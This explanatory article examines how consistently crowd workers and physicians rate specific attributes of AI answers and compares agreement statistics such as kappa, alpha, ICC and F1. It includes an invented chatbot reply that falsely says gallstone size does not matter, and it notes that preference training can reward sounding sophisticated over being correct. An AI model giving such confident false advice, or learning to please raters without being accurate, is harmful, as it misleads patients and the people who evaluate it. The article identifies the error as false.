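# How reliably crowd raters and experts judge specific attributes of AI responses

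## What are raters asked to judge, and who are they?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write long free-form answers that are hard to score automatically, so developers and researchers pay people to score them. A rater may give an overall preference, judging which of two responses is better or how good one response is as a whole, or an attribute rating, judging a single property of the response such as its accuracy, tone or harmfulness. Raters range from members of the public who sign up on an online platform to physicians with decades of practice. How far a score can be trusted depends on both the property and the rater.

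An invented example will help. A woman writes to a chatbot that an ultrasound scan found a single gallstone, 3.5 centimetres across. She has no pain and wants to know whether she has to do anything. The chatbot answers:

> That must have been unsettling to hear, and it's sensible of you to ask. Most people with gallstones never have any trouble from them. The size of the stone makes no difference, so you can safely leave it alone as long as you feel well. You should see a doctor straight away if you get strong pain under your ribs on the right, a fever, or yellowing of the skin or eyes. You're welcome to come back if anything else worries you.

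The answer is warm, reads well, and is mostly sound, but the sentence about size is false. Gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer, and a doctor who knew this might well send her to a surgeon. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the link between size and cancer as an example of the specialist knowledge a reader needs to spot harmful advice.

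### What an overall preference leaves out

Suppose a rater prefers this warm answer to a curt one that gets the size right. The dataset records only which answer the rater preferred. The rater may have missed the error, noticed it but decided that the kindness outweighed it, or simply liked the longer answer. An overall score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show the rater's reasons either.

With attribute ratings, a well-informed rater could give the answer 5 for tone and a low score for accuracy, and mark it as potentially harmful because the woman may skip an appointment she needs. A rater who knows nothing about gallstones would give it 5 for both and no mark for harm. Attribute ratings let raters record an error they notice, but don't guarantee that anyone will notice it.

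*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well an overall score reflects specific errors. One group of crowd raters (people recruited online, without relevant qualifications) checked 900 responses for ten types of error, marking each type as present or absent. A separate group gave the same responses an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting what the user had written lowered it much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it appeared in fewer than 1% of responses, too few to estimate its effect reliably. The regression also covered only errors that the first group had noticed. An error that nobody notices, like the gallstone error,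 would presumably not lower the score at all.

### What developers do with the ratings

One use of raters' judgements is to train chatbots. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the judgements, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt by overall quality. If raters keep preferring answers like the gallstone one, this kind of training rewards the model for being more reassuring but not for getting the size of the stone right.

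Newer work keeps more of the information raters provide. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies how AI agents should handle private information, compares two ways of turning human annotations into a reward. In the first, an AI judge reads the annotations for a prompt while scoring new responses to it. In the second, a reward model learns from the annotations across the whole training set, then scores new responses without annotations as input.

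Ratings are also used to evaluate finished models and, increasingly, to check the AI judges that do much of the evaluating. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates each labelled 3,600 model answers as correct or not, and the researchers used the majority vote to test an AI judge that compared the answers with known correct ones. For safety data, raters mark which requests or responses are harmful so that developers can train a model to avoid them or count how often it fails. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the company's crowd work as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

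In *HelpSteer*, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that preference data don't specify what made the better response better, so a model can learn to favor something incidental, such as length. They therefore had raters score about 37,000 responses separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. They trained one model to predict those scores, then trained a chatbot to write responses that match requested scores. Raising the requested verbosity increased the average response length from about 422 characters to 1,125.

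When Wang and colleagues left the correctness scores out of training, the chatbot's result on MT Bench, a helpfulness test marked by GPT-4, fell from 7.54 to 6.92, while the reading level of its prose rose by about a third of a school grade. They took this as a sign that a model can learn to sound sophisticated without being factual. Rating responses separately is also more practical than comparing every pair, because ten responses need 10 ratings but 45 comparisons.

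Separate scores for each attribute may still contain less independent information than they seem to. In HelpSteer, correctness and helpfulness scores were strongly correlated (0.85). Correct answers are more helpful, but a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the individual scores, would produce the same pattern.

### Expertise and training

People often conflate domain expertise with training in the rating task when they sort raters into "crowd" and "expert". Domain expertise is professional knowledge of the response's subject. Training in the rating task means having learned to apply a particular rubric, which gives written definitions of the attributes and of each point on the scale. A gastroenterologist can spot a false sentence about large gallstones but may not know whether it makes an otherwise good answer a 2 or a 4, and a contractor trained on the rubric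 may know how to score that error but not notice it.

The rubric can greatly affect the score. *HealMed* (2026) rates medical answers on a scale that gives 2 out of 5 to a response "partly opposed to consensus" and allows only minor ambiguity or imprecision at 4. Armbruster and colleagues gave their physicians a five-star scale on which 3 meant partially correct and 4 mostly correct. A gastroenterologist who spotted the error in the gallstone answer could honestly give it a 2 on the first scale and a 4 on the second.

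Studies have used raters with all four combinations of domain expertise and training. The raters Hosking and colleagues recruited on Prolific had neither. They were native English speakers with a perfect approval record on earlier tasks, which selects for care rather than knowledge of the subject. The roughly 200 contractors who annotated HelpSteer had training but no domain expertise. They passed preliminary assignments that included an English test, studied guidelines with worked examples, and took a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses.

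In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five licensed physicians rated answers from three leading chatbots to 30 patient questions. They scored logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm from 1 to 5. The methods section mentions no rater training, either through a practice round or a discussion of what a 3 should mean.

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), which introduced the medical model Med-PaLM, comes closest to combining the two. Three clinicians assessed the same 25 question-and-answer pairs from each dataset, and the researchers revised the instructions and examples until the clinicians rated in similar ways. Nine clinicians then used the finished instructions for the main rating, but each answer got only one rating, so these ratings can't show how well the nine agreed.

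Data vendors such as Scale AI, Toloka and Turing are replacing low-cost workers with highly skilled specialists, according to The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering*. The article mostly concerns specialists who write difficult tasks for models, which is a different job from rating. Hiring specialists also does not settle what each score on a rating scale means.

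Lay people and experts are also hard to compare because the two groups often answer different questions. The ten lay participants in the study by Afolabi and colleagues rated actionability, ease of understanding and trustworthiness, but not accuracy. The five lay raters for Med-PaLM judged only whether an answer addressed the question's intent and how helpful it was. Patients could give the gallstone answer 5 for ease of understanding and physicians could give it 2 for accuracy without the two groups disagreeing.

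Armbruster and colleagues asked both groups one question about usefulness. Physicians rated ChatGPT's potentially harmful answers as less useful than its others (3.93 against 4.59 out of 5), but patients did not. This difference between the groups is real, but the comparison favors the physicians, because the same physicians had decided which answers counted as potentially harmful.

### Reliability and validity

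Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or one rater on two occasions, give the same response the same rating. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures the intended attribute. Ratings can be reliable without being valid. Suppose five crowd raters all give the gallstone answer full marks for accuracy when it is not fully accurate. Their scores agree perfectly but are not a valid measure of accuracy. They may instead reflect how confident and well written the answer is.

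Hosking and colleagues found something similar in practice. Their crowd raters agreed fairly well on whether a response contained a factual error, scoring 0.64 on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a second experiment, the three researchers labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Compared with those labels, the crowd reported too few factual errors, and the shortfall was larger when the response had an assertive tone. Raters are likely to miss an error like the flat statement that the size of a stone makes no difference. The researchers' labels are only an estimate of the truth, which they acknowledge by putting "expert" in quotation marks.

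If five raters score the same answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for accuracy, at most one of them can be right, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Averaging the scores of many such raters may still be useful if some err high and others err low. But it won't correct an error they all share, such as a false belief about gallstones, however many raters there are.

### Three kinds of attribute

What makes a rating valid depends on the attribute. A rating of accuracy is valid if it matches the facts, whatever other raters think. For example, a 3.5 cm gallstone either raises the risk of cancer or doesn't, so one rater who disagrees with four others about it may be right.

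Researchers usually rely on a panel of experts to establish the truth. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each of 150 AI responses was accurate, and the researchers combined the votes into a label of high or low accuracy. The paper contains two versions of the rule for combining votes, and they give different labels when three physicians approve a response and one rejects it. The scoring version labels that response highly accurate, while the version in the main text requires that no physician answered "No". The Med-PaLM researchers asked clinicians whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, and let them reply that no clear consensus existed. A consensus can be mistaken, but it gives raters a standard outside their own opinion.

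Other attributes depend on a convention. How empathetic the gallstone answer is, for example, depends on what people decide to count as empathy in a text. A coding scheme defines this by listing behaviours for raters to look for. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports such coding for doctors' and chatbots' replies on an online forum, with categories that include validation, active listening and encouragement of follow-up. Under such a scheme, the opening words of the gallstone answer would probably count as validation and its last sentence as encouragement of follow-up. Coders who disagree can go back to the definition, and if that doesn't resolve the disagreement, the definition needs revising.

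The same study also collected plain impressions of empathy from lay participants, who gave higher ratings to replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. Their ratings therefore reflected beliefs about the author as well as the text. This is a problem if the researcher wants to assess the text alone, but it may not be if the goal is to learn how patients perceive a reply.

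The last group of attributes depends on values. Harmfulness is the main example, though part of it is factual. Two physicians could agree on how likely a large stone is to lead to cancer but disagree about how much added risk makes an answer unacceptable. The Med-PaLM framework reduced the room for such disagreement by having raters judge the extent of possible harm separately from its likelihood, and consider only physical and mental health, assuming someone acts on the answer. Each clinician still had to decide how to weigh extent against likelihood.

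Armbruster and colleagues had three specialists judge each of ChatGPT's 100 answers, saying yes or no to whether it contained potentially harmful advice. The specialists flagged 16 answers, but for 15 of them only one of the three objected. The lone objector may have known something the other two had missed, as with the gallstone, or may have known the same facts and tolerated less risk. A majority vote would discard a correct warning in the first case and settle a difference in values in the second, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

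## How is agreement between raters measured?

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the percentage of responses that two raters label the same way. It can be high even when raters disagree about which responses are faulty, if they pass most of them. Two raters who passed every response without reading it would agree 100% of the time. The three specialists in Armbruster and colleagues' study mostly objected to different answers, but on average any two of them agreed on about 90% of the 100 answers, because all three had passed 84 of them.

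Most studies report a coefficient that compares the raters' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The right coefficient depends on whether the raters choose labels or give scores, how many raters there are, and whether they all rate every response.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who sort the same responses into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

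Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two raters check 100 responses for harm. Both mark the same 2 responses as harmful, each marks 3 more that the other passes, and neither marks the remaining 92. They agree on 94 responses. Each rater marks 5% of the responses. If they did so at random, they would both mark 0.25% of responses (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

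Now suppose the responses come from a test meant to provoke harmful answers. Both raters mark the same 47 as harmful, each marks 3 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 47. They again agree on 94 of the 100, but each now marks half the responses as harmful, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.88.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It uses the same formula, but averages agreement over all pairs of raters and calculates chance agreement from all the raters' pooled labels. Only one answer drew objections from more than one of Armbruster and colleagues' three specialists. Kappa is about 0.00 if two of them objected to it and 0.11 if all three did, so their 90% agreement was little or no better than chance would produce.

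### Rare labels

Two pairs of raters who agree equally often can get very different kappas, depending on how common each label is. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two examiners judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were too abnormal for the dogs to breed. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, passing 52 and failing 1, and kappa was 0.18. Kowalska and colleagues then altered the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 passes and 26 fails, and kappa rose to 0.77.

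The same thing happens with judgements of tone. In *HANDLE WITH CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026), GPT-5 described the tone of Reddit comments in one word each, and three experts judged whether 207 of these labels were acceptable. Each pair of experts agreed on about 95% of the labels, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.38. Wen and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because the experts accepted nearly every label. They prefer Gwet's AC1, which was 0.94.

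AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports the objection behind it, that kappa bases chance agreement on all the ratings, although raters presumably guess on only some of them. With two labels, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the overall share of one label. In the first harm example, that is 9.5% instead of 90.5%, and AC1 is 0.93.

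The low kappa for the tone labels is partly an artefact, but it also reflects real disagreement about which labels were bad. The first two experts rejected 8 and 9 labels and disagreed about 11, so they rejected only 3 of the same labels. AC1 is barely affected by such disagreement when raters accept almost everything. If two raters each mark 3 of 100 responses as harmful and never mark the same one, they still agree on 94%. Kappa is then −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94, close to its maximum of 1.

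The choice of coefficient should therefore depend on what the ratings are for. Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to know what share of GPT-5's labels was acceptable, and the three experts' totals (199, 198 and 197 out of 207) measure that well. Someone who wants to find the harmful responses in a batch needs raters who pick out the same ones, and kappa measures that better.

Reporting agreement on each label separately is often clearer. For harm, this is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of responses both raters marked harmful and b and c are the numbers each marked alone. In the first example, agreement is 40% on harmful responses and 97% on harmless ones, while in the second it is 94% on both. The dog examiners' figures were 94% for passes and 22% for fails. Kowalska and colleagues also describe an adjusted kappa called PABAK, which is twice the observed agreement minus 1, so it is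 0.88 in both harm examples and adds no information beyond percent agreement.

Rare labels also make kappa unstable. In the first harm example, each rater marked 5 responses, with 2 in common. Kappa would have been 0.58 with 3 in common and 0.16 with only 1. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting a confidence interval with every coefficient, and this instability is a good reason to do so. For the dogs' left eyes, the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38.

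### Scores on a scale

On a scale from 1 to 5, Cohen's kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa, for two raters who use an ordered scale, takes the size of the gap into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two raters' scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Researchers find the gap expected by chance by pairing every score from one rater with every score from the other, regardless of which response each score is for. The formula squares each gap, so two physicians who rated the gallstone answer's accuracy 2 and 4 would count as four times as far apart as two who rated it 3 and 4.

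Krippendorff's alpha has the same form but is more flexible:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement comes from comparing ratings of the same response, and expected disagreement comes from comparing ratings drawn from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to count a disagreement. For categories it is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical scores it is the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits crowd work, where each person may rate only a few responses. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) chose it partly for that reason in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*. When two raters assign every response to a category, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa, and both are 0.37 in the first harm example. They aren't equivalent, although James describes them that way, because only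 alpha pools the raters' labels to calculate chance agreement.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is meant for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in the scores comes from real differences between responses. The version called ICC(2,1) applies to a single rater's score and treats the raters as a random sample from a larger pool:

ICC(2,1) = response variance / (response variance + rater variance + residual variance)

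Rater variance arises because some raters consistently score higher than others. Residual variance is what the other two terms don't explain, such as variance from a careless click or one rater's dislike of a particular answer.

Suppose a lenient rater gives three responses 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter rater gives them 4, 3 and 2. Their scores correlate perfectly because the second rater's are always one point lower. The average scores for the three responses are 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which have a variance of 1. The raters' own averages are 4 and 3, which have a variance of 0.5. The raters differ only by that constant point, so the residual variance is 0, and ICC(2,1) is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0), or 0.67.

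Other coefficients give quite different results for the same six scores:

| Coefficient | Data it suits | Value for 5, 4, 3 against 4, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, two raters | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, two raters | −0.29 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Ordered scale, two raters | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared gaps | Numerical scores, any number of raters, missing ratings allowed | 0.55 |
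| ICC(2,1) | Numerical scores, with leniency counted as error | 0.67 |
| ICC(3,1) | Numerical scores, with leniency ignored | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | Numerical scores, to see whether they rise and fall together | 1.00 |

ICC(3,1) differs from ICC(2,1) only in leaving out rater variance. If both raters score every response and the researcher only wants to know which response is best, differences in leniency don't matter and ICC(3,1) is a reasonable choice. Leniency does matter if each response goes to only one rater, since a chatbot whose answers happen to reach the more lenient rater will look better than it is. It also matters if developers discard every response that scores below 4. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) recommend reporting both versions whenever raters differ in leniency, because the gap between the two shows how much of the disagreement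 is due to leniency.

Neither version of the ICC reveals leniency that all the raters share. Only differences between the raters lower the ICC, and Liljequist and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged.

### A narrow range of quality

The ICC is a share of the total variation, so it depends on the responses as well as the raters. Suppose differences between raters and residual error together add a variance of 0.5 to the scores. If the responses come from a mix of weak and strong chatbots and vary in quality with a variance of 2, the ICC is 2 / 2.5, or 0.80. If the same raters then score responses from one strong chatbot, nearly all of which deserve a 4 or a 5, the variance in quality might be only 0.25. The ICC falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33, even though the raters are as precise as before. Weighted kappa and alpha fall for a similar reason, because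 the disagreement expected by chance is small when all the scores are close together.

This is called range restriction, and it will affect attribute ratings more as chatbots improve. A low coefficient for a set of polished answers may mean that the raters were careless or that the answers differed little. The typical gap between two raters' scores for the same response helps show which, because it would be about the same in both of the sets above.

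Range restriction and prevalence make it unsafe to rank studies by their agreement coefficients. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* compared hospitals' administrative data with what reviewers found in patients' charts. In a random sample, where about 8% of patients had had a heart attack, the two sources disagreed about heart attacks in 5.5% of cases. In a second sample, where about 30% had had one, they disagreed in 12.0%. Kappa was nevertheless higher in the second sample, partly because heart attacks were more common there.

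Studies of AI responses also differ in how many points their scales have, which coefficient they report, and whether it describes one rater or the average of several. If one study reports an alpha of 0.5 for crowd raters and another reports an ICC of 0.7 for physicians, the physicians aren't necessarily more consistent. To find out, researchers would need both groups to rate the same responses on the same scale, and would need to calculate the same coefficient for each.

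### Where the thresholds come from

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word, most often from the scale that the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement is slight for a kappa of up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch described the divisions as arbitrary. They introduced the scale to help discuss one example, in which neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and did not base it on evidence about how much disagreement is tolerable.

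In 1994, Domenic Cicchetti proposed another set of bands for judging psychological tests: poor below 0.40, fair from 0.40 to 0.59, good from 0.60 to 0.74, and excellent from 0.75 up. For the ICC, many medical papers use stricter bands by Terry Koo and Mae Li, published in a chiropractic journal in 2016. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* gives these as poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9, and excellent above that. An ICC of 0.45 is fair by Cicchetti's standard and poor by Koo and Li's.

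Researchers sometimes mix up the scales. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* prints Cicchetti's bands but credits them to Koo and Li. It then calls its ICC of 0.751 good, which is correct under Koo and Li's bands, but the bands it prints would rate that value excellent.

The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800. These cut-offs come from a rule he and his colleagues adopted in the 1960s for research on television violence. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) uses the same cut-offs for alpha, but calls both its alpha of 0.81 and its ICC of 0.84 "almost perfect", a label Landis and Koch proposed for kappa values.

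A coefficient of 0.62 counts as substantial agreement on Landis and Koch's scale and meets the 0.6 minimum that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as a rule of thumb, but it is too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. None of these standards accounts for prevalence or range, so the same raters' agreement can drop from "almost perfect" to "fair" when they move from a test full of harmful responses to ordinary ones.

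*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings. A company that averages thousands of ratings to compare two chatbots can tolerate far more disagreement about any one response than a hospital that lets a single rater decide whether an answer is safe to send to a patient. James also mentions a proposal to compare agreement with the level achieved when the same task is repeated, instead of using fixed cut-offs.

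### Averaging several raters

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of k raters' scores will be from the reliability of one rater's, R:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The reliability of an average of k raters' scores can be calculated from the intraclass correlation (ICC). If raters make their errors independently, averaging k scores divides the error variance by k. The variance between responses stays the same, so it makes up a larger share of the total variance.

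Averaging ratings can increase reliability a lot. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 participants rated the accuracy of the same six items. The ICC(2,1) was 0.31, so a single participant's rating was fairly unreliable. By the formula, reliability would be 0.69 for the average of 5 such participants, 0.82 for 10, and 0.99 for all 265. The last figure matches the ICC(3,k) that the study reports for the average. A reader who saw only the 0.99 might well conclude, wrongly, that the participants agreed closely.

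Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the raters share, so the formula doesn't apply to them. These errors do the most damage when they vary from response to response, because they then raise the ICC just as real differences between the responses would. If most raters miss more of a response's mistakes when it sounds assertive, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters did, their accuracy ratings will be more consistent but less accurate.

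Suppose differences in the real accuracy of responses contribute a variance of 1 to their ratings, and a taste for confident prose that all the raters share contributes another 1. Each rater's own errors contribute 2, and the three sources are uncorrelated. The ICC for one rater is (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.50. With ten raters, the average rating has a reliability of 0.91, but its correlation with real accuracy is only 0.67. An unlimited number of raters would raise the reliability to 1 and the correlation to 0.71.

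James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can also produce high agreement, and that tight deadlines may do so by pushing raters towards the same superficial judgements.

### F1 scores and the "true" label

Researchers can only detect a shared error by comparing the ratings with something other than the raters' own opinions. They often take a label from an expert panel as the truth and report how well each rater matches it, using an F1 score. For a yes-or-no question this is:

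F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 score combines the share of a rater's harmful labels that are correct with the share of truly harmful responses that the rater labeled harmful. It has the same formula as agreement on a single label. If either rater's labels in the first harm example were treated as correct, the other rater would have an F1 of 0.40 for harmful responses.

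F1 is harder to interpret when the ratings are scores on a scale. Suppose five responses have true accuracy scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a slightly lenient rater gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. If F1 is calculated for each point on the scale separately and then averaged, it is only 0.13, because the rater matches the true score once and near misses count as complete misses. Quadratic weighted kappa for the same scores is 0.80.

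F1 also depends on the number of points on the scale. If all the points are equally common, a rater who guesses at random will have an average F1 of about 0.33 on a 3-point scale and 0.14 on a 7-point scale. A lower F1 on the longer scale therefore doesn't mean the raters were worse.

Researchers can avoid near misses by turning the scale into a yes-or-no question, but then the result depends on the cut-off. The lenient rater's scores give an F1 of 0.89 if a 2 or more counts as accurate, but 0.67 if only a 5 counts. The range can be wider with real data. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) got results from 45 to 94.7 out of 100 for one comparison by moving the cut-off.

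F1 also treats every disagreement with the "true" label as the rater's mistake, even when the label is questionable. If three of Shekar and colleagues' physicians approved a response and one rejected it, a crowd rater who called it inaccurate would be counted as wrong under one of the paper's two voting rules and right under the other.

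## Are attribute ratings more consistent than overall preferences?

There is good reason to expect attribute ratings to be more consistent, because raters don't have to decide how much each attribute matters. Suppose two raters agree that the gallstone answer is kind and that its sentence about size is false. They give it the same scores for tone and accuracy, but may still disagree about whether it is better than a curt, correct answer, because one cares more about kindness and the other about accuracy.

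Rating attributes separately can remove one source of disagreement between raters but add another. Raters who score an answer have to decide whether its mistakes make it a 2 or a 3, and they may draw that line in different places, whereas raters who compare two answers only have to pick the better one. Most of the evidence on which effect is larger comes from the successors to NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, whose raters both scored and compared answers.

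### Agreement on five attributes

Only one person rated each response in HelpSteer, so the dataset can't be used to measure how well raters agreed. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), had at least three people rate every response. About 1,000 US-based raters, hired through Scale AI, scored the same five attributes on the same 0-to-4 scale, with similar guidelines and screening. The raters had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers removed prompts that contained code because the raters couldn't judge it. Each rater scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to score them by the same standard. If the first three raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response.

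Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa at three stages of the project. The last column gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the finished dataset.

| Attribute | Initial ratings | After clearer guidelines and some selection | After dropping disputed responses | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | – |
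| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

Coherence looks much harder to judge than helpfulness largely because the responses hardly differed in coherence, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. By a rough calculation, two raters typically differed by about 0.9 points on each of the five attributes in the finished dataset, if the published standard deviations describe the average of three raters' scores. Kappa is higher for helpfulness and correctness mainly because the responses varied more on those two.

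### Clearer guidelines or selection?

Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, with 0.241 of that rise coming between the first two stages. In that period, Wang and colleagues and Scale AI clarified the guidelines for unclear cases, such as whether coherence covers earlier turns of the conversation and how to rate helpfulness when the request is ambiguous. Reviewers checked every annotation at least twice, and Scale AI removed annotations by people it didn't trust or who often disagreed with others. Where as many as five people had rated a response, the dataset kept only the ratings from the three who agreed most. The paper reports only the combined effect of these changes, so we can't tell how much of the 0.241 rise came from better guidelines and how much from selecting which annotations to keep.

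In the last stage, the researchers only removed data. They dropped every prompt for which the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points on either response, about 10% of the samples. This added 0.085 to kappa for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, but only 0.041 for coherence and about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. One would expect this pattern, since filtering on helpfulness should raise agreement on another attribute only to the extent that the two are correlated. Across all stages, the project discarded about half of all annotations.

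Removing responses on which raters disagree can make even random ratings seem to agree. If three raters gave every response a random whole number from 0 to 4, and researchers kept only the responses whose three scores were within 2 points of each other, they would keep 52% of the responses, and weighted kappa for those would be 0.50. The HelpSteer2 raters weren't guessing, and the final filter removed a far smaller share of responses, so it inflated kappa by much less.

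*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same project, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. After scoring both responses, the raters said which one they preferred and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. The weighted kappa for these preferences was 0.489 as collected. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three most similar preferences for each pair of responses and dropped the 10% of pairs for which even those three were more than 2 points apart. Both figures come from the same set of preferences, collected under the same guidelines, so selection accounts for the entire rise.

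That is slightly more than the total rise for helpfulness scores (0.326), so selection could explain all of the improvement in HelpSteer2. A rise of 0.194 in agreement on verbosity during the middle stage hints that the guidelines helped too. Verbosity hardly correlates with helpfulness, so keeping the raters who agreed on helpfulness shouldn't have changed agreement on verbosity much. But HelpSteer2 describes the three raters only as those "most in agreement", so the vendor may have compared them on every attribute.

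Discarding outlying ratings may still be sensible when training a model, because a few careless scores can do damage. Like a majority vote, though, it can remove the judgement of the only rater who noticed an error. The 0.79 figure also measures agreement between people chosen because they agreed, so a company that pays for one rating per response and keeps all of them should expect agreement closer to 0.47.

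### Agreement on overall preferences

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by four raters recruited on Prolific. The raters said which response was better and whether it was significantly or only slightly better, or called a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of just 0.268 for these preferences. It also reports agreement of 0.389 for preferences calculated from the HelpSteer2 ratings by subtracting each rater's helpfulness score for one response from their score for the other.

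The 0.791 for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 is much higher than these figures, but this doesn't show that attribute ratings are far more consistent than preferences, because the 0.389 also comes from attribute ratings. Zhang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores, but restored the ones that the original team had discarded for disagreement. Most of the difference therefore reflects how each team handled the scores.

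Subtraction can lower agreement further. The reliability of a difference between two scores depends on the reliability of each score, R, and on the correlation r between the scores of the two responses in a pair:

reliability of the difference = (R − r) / (1 − r)

The formula assumes that both scores are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If R is 0.6 and r is 0.3, the difference has a reliability of only 0.43. It is less reliable because subtraction removes what the two responses share because of the prompt, such as both being correct on an easy question, but keeps the errors in both scores. In practice, a lenient rater is usually lenient to both responses, so subtraction also cancels out the leniency, which partly offsets the loss.

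The MultiPref figure describes real preferences, but they came from different raters, who judged different responses and could call a tie. A fair test would have the same raters judge both attributes and overall preference on the same responses, and would calculate the same coefficient for each before any ratings were discarded. Ideally, the scales would also have the same number of points.

The HelpSteer2 project allows a fairly direct comparison because the same raters gave both kinds of judgement. Before selection, agreement was 0.489 for preferences, 0.465 for helpfulness, 0.472 for correctness, and between 0.169 and 0.342 for coherence, complexity and verbosity, so none of the attributes was rated more consistently than preferences. The comparison is imperfect because the preference scale has six points and the attribute scale five, and because the attribute figures come from the initial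 collection, while the preference figure may also cover later work. After selection, agreement was 0.843 for preferences and 0.791 for helpfulness. These figures are harder to compare because the researchers selected preferences by how well raters agreed on preference, but selected attribute scores by how well they agreed on helpfulness.

The difference in helpfulness scores between the two responses in a pair also correlated with the preference at 0.90. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so direct comparison showed differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to record.

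### When separating the attributes helps

*Safe RLHF* (2023), by contrast, found more agreement on specific attributes than on overall preference. Crowd raters compared pairs of responses on helpfulness and safety separately, and agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. When the researchers repeated the work with a single overall preference and kept the rest of the procedure the same, agreement was only 61.65%. If raters picked each response about half the time, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23.

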